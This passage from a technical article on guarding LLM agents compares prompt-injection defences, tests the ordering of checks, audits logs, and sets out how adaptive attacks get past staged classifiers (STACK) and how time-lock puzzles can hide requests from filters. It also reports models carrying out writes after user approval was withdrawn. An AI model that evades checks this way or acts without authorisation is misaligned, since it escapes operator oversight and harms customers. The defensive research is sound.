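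In tests with GPT-4o, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies, and none against FIDES with its policies. These counts come from a manual review that excluded actions the policies permit and blocked calls that AgentDojo had recorded as successful attacks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which ran the FIDES policy in a different system, also reports that AgentDojo counts some blocked calls as successes.

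The result of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The labels therefore covered every place where an attack could appear. A real shop would have to guess which data to label as untrusted, and might trust a field that an attacker can write to.

Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the ordinary agent completed 84% and FIDES with its policies completed 50%. The paper's headline claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks is relative to an ordinary agent under the same kind of policies, which completed 42%. According to the paper's introduction, the hiding mechanism alone lowers usefulness by only 6.3%, but the paper's GPT-4o results show a drop of 23.7 percentage points. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better and raised completion in the travel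 tasks from 41% to 68%.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) retested FIDES with o4-mini, requiring a person's approval for calls that broke a policy. FIDES completed 75.7% of tasks and scored 36.8 on the paper's measure of human workload. A modified version called Prudentia completed 73.2% and scored 19.2. According to *APPA* (2026), Prudentia shows the model the labels and policies so it can plan around them. Much of the lost usefulness can evidently be recovered if someone is available to approve calls.

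| System and test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the system | Tasks completed without an attack, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, original AgentDojo test | 39.9%; 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, 2026 retest on AgentDojo, five models | 1.8–52.4%; 0.5–7.7% | 63–90%; 58–79% |
| Progent, 2026 retest on open-ended tasks, two models | 50.5–59.1%; 4.1–12.7% | 37–47%; 2–7% |
| CaMeL, 2026 retest on AgentDojo, five models | 1.8–52.4%; 0–1.8% | 63–90%; 26–53% |
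| FIDES, original AgentDojo test | 152 attacks; none | 84%; 50% |

The rows come from different models and attacks, so they don't rank the systems.

### From prompt injection to late checks

All of these experiments measure prompt injection. None tests what happens when a check is delayed or cancelled, or when a call takes a route that avoids it.

They still provide indirect evidence about ordering faults, because they show how much a misled agent can do when no other check catches the attack. A shop faces a similar situation when its fraud check returns a verdict too late. If the limits on tools and data were in force before the agent started, they still apply. The shop can reasonably expect the same kind of protection, though not the same percentages.

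Limiting data access can't be relied on to reduce the harm from a missed check if the same fault affects the access limit itself. Progent, CaMeL and FIDES all check a call before the tool runs, so each is a blocking check and must be on every path to a tool. Progent's rules aren't applied to a forged call that enters the dispatch layer after Progent's check. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap when users add Progent to a finished product by routing its traffic through a separate program, because calls to the product's built-in tools don't pass through that program.

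Limits enforced outside the application are more reliable. If the payment provider accepts refunds only up to the original price, and the database gives Ana's token access only to Ana's orders, those limits apply to forged calls as well as genuine ones. The shop should enforce its simplest and most important limits outside the application, and use a system like Progent for the finer rules that change with each task.

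### Objections

The rules take a lot of work to write, and mistakes are easy to make. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent, though Progent's results suggest that a language model can write most of the rules for well-defined tasks. The shop's most valuable rules are also short. "Customers see only their own orders" is one condition in the database, and it doesn't change with the request. The paper adds that planted text might lead Progent's automatic updates to relax the rules. The solver protects against this only if a person or a fixed policy refuses bad expansions.

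The loss of usefulness is a more serious objection. Users may switch the protection off if it halves the number of tasks an agent completes. Newer designs may reduce this loss. ROPE, which traces where each sensitive argument came from, completed 43.3% of the open-ended tasks with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 46.7% without a defence, and held attack success to 2.9%. Ma and several colleagues also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. For now, the results support strict limits where the tasks are predictable. The shop's assistant, which looks up orders and issues refunds, loses little from them, while a general office assistant could lose most of its usefulness.

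Access limits do not stop a model from producing harmful text based on its training. A model with no tools and no documents can still write dangerous instructions or abusive replies to a customer. To keep such text from reaching customers, the shop has to hold the answer on the server until a check has finished.

A model can still misuse data it is allowed to read. Ana's assistant is allowed to read her address, but it shouldn't tell it to whoever is calling from her telephone. *Permit* (2026) argues that filtering documents gives little assurance about how a model uses the information that remains, and proposes controlling that use inside the model while it writes. A model can also infer restricted information from harmless facts. If document 2 gives the normal time for a refund and document 5 says that only a fraud review takes longer, the model can work out why Ana is waiting without reading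 document 1.

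## How is the order of checks tested, and what can a correct order not stop?

A developer at Ana's shop can find many ordering faults without writing a hostile prompt, because these faults depend on when a check finishes and which route a request takes. The developer needs a test copy of the application, a refund tool that only records that it ran, and a harmless marker phrase, such as "blue giraffe 7", that every check in the test copy always blocks. The developer then interferes with the checks and watches everything that leaves the server.

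| Test | What the developer does | The application passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Makes one check wait a minute before it returns a verdict | During that minute, no text that it guards reaches the browser, the saved conversation or an email, and no tool that it guards runs |
| Cancellation | Presses Stop or disconnects while the check is running | The user has only text that the check had already allowed, and no tool starts without a verdict |
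| Failure | Crashes the check, cuts its connection or makes it return nonsense | The application blocks the effect and records the failure |
| Every entrance | Sends the marker phrase by chat, email, file upload and each handoff between agents | The application blocks it every time, and the log contains a verdict for each attempt |

An ordinary request must also succeed when nobody interferes, or an application that blocks everything would pass all four tests.

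Delaying the parallel fraud check by a minute would show that the application doesn't wait for it, even though the check always finished first on a quiet test server. The developer should delay each check separately, because a check on the answer may work while the tools have no protection. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) places its check just before the final reply, on the grounds that checking after every call would make the agent noticeably slower. Its pipeline holds the reply until the check finishes, so it would pass the delay test for text. But the shop's refund tool would run before that check, so it would fail the test unless it had its own check.

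To test cancellation, the developer should cancel at several moments, including after the model has written a tool call but before the check on that call has finished. The developer should then reopen the conversation to see whether the application saved any unchecked text.

Testing a check by making it fail in only one way isn't enough, because products often have separate settings for different failures. Fiddler, a company that sells guardrails, documents a connector that by default blocks requests (fails closed) when it can't reach Fiddler's service, but lets them through (fails open) when a detector inside the service fails. A developer who tested only by disconnecting the network would wrongly conclude that the connector always fails closed. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes separate settings in its DefenseClaw product for a gateway that can't be reached and for one that returns a broken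 answer. Both settings fail open by default.

The application can also crash at a bad moment, such as just after sending a payment request. *Safe by Accident* (2026) tests code written by language models by crashing it, running it again and examining what the second run leaves behind, in two configurations that differ only in a guarantee supplied by a software library. The shop can run the same kind of test against the payment provider's test system, where at most one refund should appear after the restart. Repeating the test without the idempotency key shows whether the shop's own code or the provider prevented a second refund.

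API7 warns that its gateway runs no guardrails on file uploads and downloads, even if the customer has set them to fail closed. Its usage records don't show the gap. In the agent toolkits LangChain and LangGraph, a developer might put the refund check in a callback, a function the toolkit calls when a particular event occurs. According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a callback's return value doesn't work there as a veto that fails closed. Testing every entrance with the marker phrase would expose both faults.

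These tests are most useful if the developer can repeat them exactly after each code change. *ContinuityBench* (2026), which studies how applications switch between model providers, fixes in advance the turn at which the provider will fail in each of 150 conversations, so both systems under comparison face the same failures. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, replay recorded actions without running a model. Before each run, they send an action that the policy must refuse, and they start measuring only after the control has refused it and logged the refusal. Otherwise they might record a bypass when the control hadn't started yet.

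### Auditing the log

Tests cover only the situations a developer thinks of, but an automatic audit can examine every real request. It checks that the log entry for each effect refers to an earlier "allow" verdict on the same content. To make the content comparable, the application logs a hash of every proposed tool call or piece of text, then logs the hash again with the verdict and with the effect. A single counter numbers the log entries, so their order doesn't depend on the servers' clocks.

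This trace of Ana's kettle refund passes:

```
1  proposed  refund(order 4417, €60)          hash a91f
2  verdict   V81: allow                       hash a91f
3  effect    refund tool started, cites V81   hash a91f
4  proposed  "I have refunded €60."           hash 5c02
5  verdict   V82: allow                       hash 5c02
6  effect    text sent, cites V82             hash 5c02
```

This one fails twice:

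```
1  proposed  refund(order 4417, €60)          hash a91f
2  effect    refund tool started, cites V90   hash a91f
3  verdict   V90: allow                       hash a91f
4  proposed  "I have refunded €60."           hash 5c02
5  verdict   V91: allow                       hash 5c02
6  effect    text sent, cites V91             hash e7d4
```

The application assigns a verdict's number when the check starts, which is how line 2 can cite a verdict that doesn't exist yet. The audit program needs only a few lines:

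```
for each effect e:
    v = the verdict that e cites
    report a fault unless v exists and v.decision = allow
                      and v.line < e.line
                      and v.hash = e.hash
                      and no earlier effect cites v
```

The audit reports line 2 because the refund started before its verdict arrived, and line 6 because the application changed the text after the check, perhaps by translating it. Ana received the right amount and a correct message, so she has no reason to complain. The audit therefore finds these faults in harmless traffic, before a "block" verdict arrives after the action has started.

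The log has to record when an effect starts. If the application writes the line only after the tool finishes, a refund that started too early can still appear below its verdict. Code that skips the check may also skip the log, so the shop should compare the log with a record that its own application doesn't write, such as the payment provider's list of refunds. Toyoda and colleagues similarly verify a control's log with a sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system. If the log lists an action as refused, they confirm that the action left no trace in the kernel.

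A matching hash doesn't show that the approval was still valid. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how an audit can go wrong even if every fact it uses is current. Suppose Marta approves a refund at version 7 of an order. The order changes to version 8, and she approves the refund again, then withdraws the second approval but forgets to withdraw the first. If the audit asks separately whether a live approval exists and whether an approval names the current version, the answer is yes both times, but no live approval covers version 8. The audit must find a single approval that meets both conditions.

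The shop also can't rely on whether the customer's task succeeded. Santos-Grueiro ran five models on three τ-bench tasks and withdrew the user's approval just before the first change to the data. Four of the models made the change anyway in all 12 of their runs, and the benchmark's official scorer counted every one as a success, because it compares only the final database.

### Searching every possible order

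The audit can find faults only in orders of events that have occurred. A model checker is a program that tries every order of events that a simplified description of the pipeline allows.

In the parallel arrangement, the fraud check starts and then returns a verdict, while the agent writes a tool call and then runs the tool. These four steps can occur in six orders, and in three of them the tool runs before the verdict. If the developer makes the tool wait for the verdict, the model checker confirms that only the three safe orders remain. With ten steps on each side there are 184,756 orders, far more than anyone would test by hand.

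A simpler search can find routes that skip a check. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts a graph of an agent's possible steps from programs written with four common toolkits. It tests whether every route to a sensitive tool includes a person's approval by deleting all the approval steps and searching for a route from the start to the tool. If it finds one, it prints the route. The same search, applied to the refund check, would print "start → email → refund tool" for the shop's email code.

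The researchers tested 18 workflows they had written themselves. Five had structural faults such as dead ends, and ten had no human approval step, though some of those arguably didn't need one. In one workflow, the search also found a missing review step on a route that ten random runs had not taken. The search took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps. Because the researchers planted many of the faults, these numbers don't show how common such faults are in real applications.

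The search is reliable only if the graph and the rules are accurate. For LangGraph programs, Agentproof recognises an approval step by the word "human" in its name, so it overlooks one called "manager_review". It treats every branch as possible, which can produce false alarms. One of its sample rules for software deployments requires an approval to follow each deployment, so a run that deploys before getting approval would satisfy it. The route search is a better choice than this rule for checking order.

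The real program may also differ from the description. *Agenra* reduces this risk by proving properties of the functions that run in its monitor, but it assumes that the ordinary Python code that passes calls to them is correct. Santos-Grueiro's proof that every logged effect had a valid approval likewise assumes that no write bypasses the component that checks approvals.

### Moving a check

Toyoda and colleagues tested what happens when one check moves. They ran the same 15 harmless actions each time, seven tool calls and eight direct actions by the agent's program, such as writing a file. In the first four rows of the table, the gateway is part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The last row uses a different control, ActPlane, which works in the operating system's kernel.

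| Position of the check | Tool calls over the web | Tool calls to local programs | Direct network connections | Other direct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of web tools | Checked | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Same gateway, other network traffic blocked | Checked | Missed | Prevented | Missed |
| Same, with local tools also sent through it | Checked | Checked | Prevented | Missed |
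| Gateway plus the agent's own permission step | Checked | Checked | Missed | Missed |
| Kernel | Missed | Missed | One of two checked | Checked |

The gateway could check only what the developer sent through it. Adding the agent's own permission step (fourth row) still left all eight direct actions unchecked. The kernel control covered most of those actions but missed every tool call, so the researchers recommend combining controls at different layers.

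The researchers identified 15 routes, but the actions used only four of them, and the conclusions about the other 11 come from analysis. The researchers also measured only whether an action reached a check, and did not test whether the check would have made the right decision. It is hard to find a direct measurement of how many more attacks succeed when the same check runs later or elsewhere.

Santos-Grueiro compared checking an approval at two different times. In paired LangChain runs, the usual method checked the approval only before the tool ran. It let through 28 writes, in 23 runs, that were no longer authorised when they took effect. A second check at the moment of writing refused all 28. This was expected, because that check applied the same rule the study used to judge the writes, so the more useful result is how many the earlier check let through. On operations that took about 50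 milliseconds, the full method took on average less than a millisecond longer than a simpler authorisation check at the same point.

### The cost of failing closed

An application that fails closed stops working when its checks do. If a check is unavailable 0.1% of the time, a shop that depends on it loses about 43 minutes of service in a 30-day month. With three such checks that fail independently, it loses about 130 minutes.

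False alarms accumulate in the same way. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* calculates that five checks in a row, each 90% accurate, would block 41% of legitimate requests (1 − 0.9⁵). This assumes each check wrongly flags 10% of those requests and their mistakes are independent. Splunk recommends a combined false-alarm rate below 2%, which allows each of the five checks about 0.4%. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of guardrails against jailbreaks, found more false alarms from guardrails that judge individual words or fragments than from those that judge whole sessions.

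Time limits can turn a slow check into an outage. By default, the gateway from LangWatch, a company that makes monitoring tools for LLM applications, refuses a request if a check doesn't finish in time. It allows up to five seconds for a check on a request or a complete response, but only 50 milliseconds for one on a chunk of streamed text. A check that takes 100 milliseconds, as in the shop's earlier example, would always miss the streaming limit. An attacker can also cause delays deliberately. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that some text keeps a reasoning guardrail running for so long that the agent can't continue. Limiting each customer's share of the checking capacity would at least keep one attacker from stopping everyone's refunds.

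Operators can accept failing open if a missed check would do little harm and an attacker would gain little by making it fail. LangWatch gives the example of removing personal details from low-stakes traffic on a best-effort basis. The shop might send an answer when its politeness check is down, but it should hold a refund when the fraud check is down. Ana could then get a message that a member of staff will process her refund later. She would have to wait, but the rest of the assistant would keep working.

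Nobody yet knows how many false alarms a new check will raise. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI applications, suggests starting in a mode that only logs what the check would have blocked. The operator then turns on blocking but still lets requests through if the check itself fails. If the application needs strict enforcement, the last step is to block requests when the check fails too. Until then, an attacker can get past the check by making it fail. The application should therefore log every request that it lets through without a verdict, and the failure test should confirm that it does.

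### When every check runs in the right place

A check can run on time, on the right text and on every route, and still allow something harmful. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested a pipeline in which one classifier checks the request, the open model Qwen3-14B writes an answer, and a second classifier checks the complete answer before the user receives it. The best classifiers were copies of Gemma 2, a smaller open model, prompted with a few worked examples. They did better than models specially trained for the job.

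The researchers set the pipeline to refuse 15% of harmless requests, more than most products could tolerate, so the conditions favoured the defence. They measured success on ClearHarm, a set of requests that have no innocent purpose.

| Attack | What the attacker used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | No knowledge of the pipeline's stages | 0% |
| Adapted to the pipeline | Which stage blocked each attempt | 71% |
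| Transferred | A different pipeline under the attacker's control | 33% |

The adapted attack finds a way past each stage in turn and then combines these bypasses. Its 71% success rate is the best of four combinations, chosen from many trial runs, so a single attempt to build such an attack might do worse. But a developer who had tested only the earlier methods would have reported that the defence stopped every attack.

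McKenzie and colleagues recommend that applications hide which stage blocked a request. An attacker who knows that a request passed the first classifier can keep the successful part and work on the next stage. Refusals should therefore look alike, for example by having the main model write all of them. Response times can also reveal the stage, so the researchers suggest running a request through every stage even after one has flagged it.

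That last measure creates its own ordering risk in an application with tools. If the shop sends a blocked request to the model just to equalise the timing, the dispatch layer must still treat the request as blocked and run no tools. The shop also pays for the extra computation.

The shop can hide which stage blocked a request and still give some reasons. The message "Refunds can't exceed the price paid" is useful to Ana and doesn't help an attacker much, because a fixed limit applies however the request is worded. The shop can record the name of the classifier that blocked a request only in its own log. But hiding the stage has a limited effect, as the transferred attack succeeded a third of the time without any information about which stage had blocked a request. To make transfer harder, the researchers advise developers to use classifiers that differ from publicly available models.

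The tested pipeline held back whole answers and used no streaming classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues expect their transferred attack to fail against such classifiers, but streaming could reveal the beginnings of harmful answers.

### Why a weaker filter can't catch everything

A better classifier would probably have stopped more of these attacks, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

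The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a known amount of computation to solve, even with many computers in parallel. Suppose a filter can use 10 units of computation on a request, the model can use 1,000, and a puzzle takes 500. Someone hides a harmful request in the puzzle and disguises the result as an ordinary message. The model can solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter can't solve it or tell that the message contains one. The filter must therefore either let the message through or block ordinary messages too. Controlled-release prompting applies a similar idea to real guardrails, using requests that take more computation to understand than a lightweight check can use.

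The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.
- The filter is significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings.
- There are many different harmless messages, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- The model follows requests that it finds in a puzzle. The researchers construct such a model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived.

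This argument doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but the researchers ask why anyone would then use the untrusted model instead of the filter. The second assumption doesn't hold for the probe in Anthropic's streaming classifiers, because it reads numbers from inside the model. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that the probe catches everything, but the probe may still miss attacks.

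Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check answers. For any model, they can describe another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the harmful answers from the first model's answers, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. Holding back the whole answer until it has been checked doesn't help, because the filter fails even with the complete text. The result matters only where harm is hard to recognise, since, as the researchers point out, a filter is trivial to build if anyone can easily tell whether an output is harmful.

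Many of the shop's rules are of this easy kind. The dispatch layer can check whether €80 is more than €60 without understanding the conversation, so a puzzle can't hide the excess. Fixed rules have also held up fairly well against attacks designed to defeat them. Toyoda and colleagues cite a test of Progent in which the defence held, although the test used only one attack template. Ma and colleagues also found low attack success against Progent and CaMeL in a broader AgentDojo retest. These attacks were meant to misuse tools, whereas STACK was meant to obtain harmful text, so the results aren't directly comparable.

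A fixed rule can't determine whether Ana's kettle arrived cracked. A classifier or a member of staff has to judge that, and may get it wrong even if the shop runs its checks in the right order.
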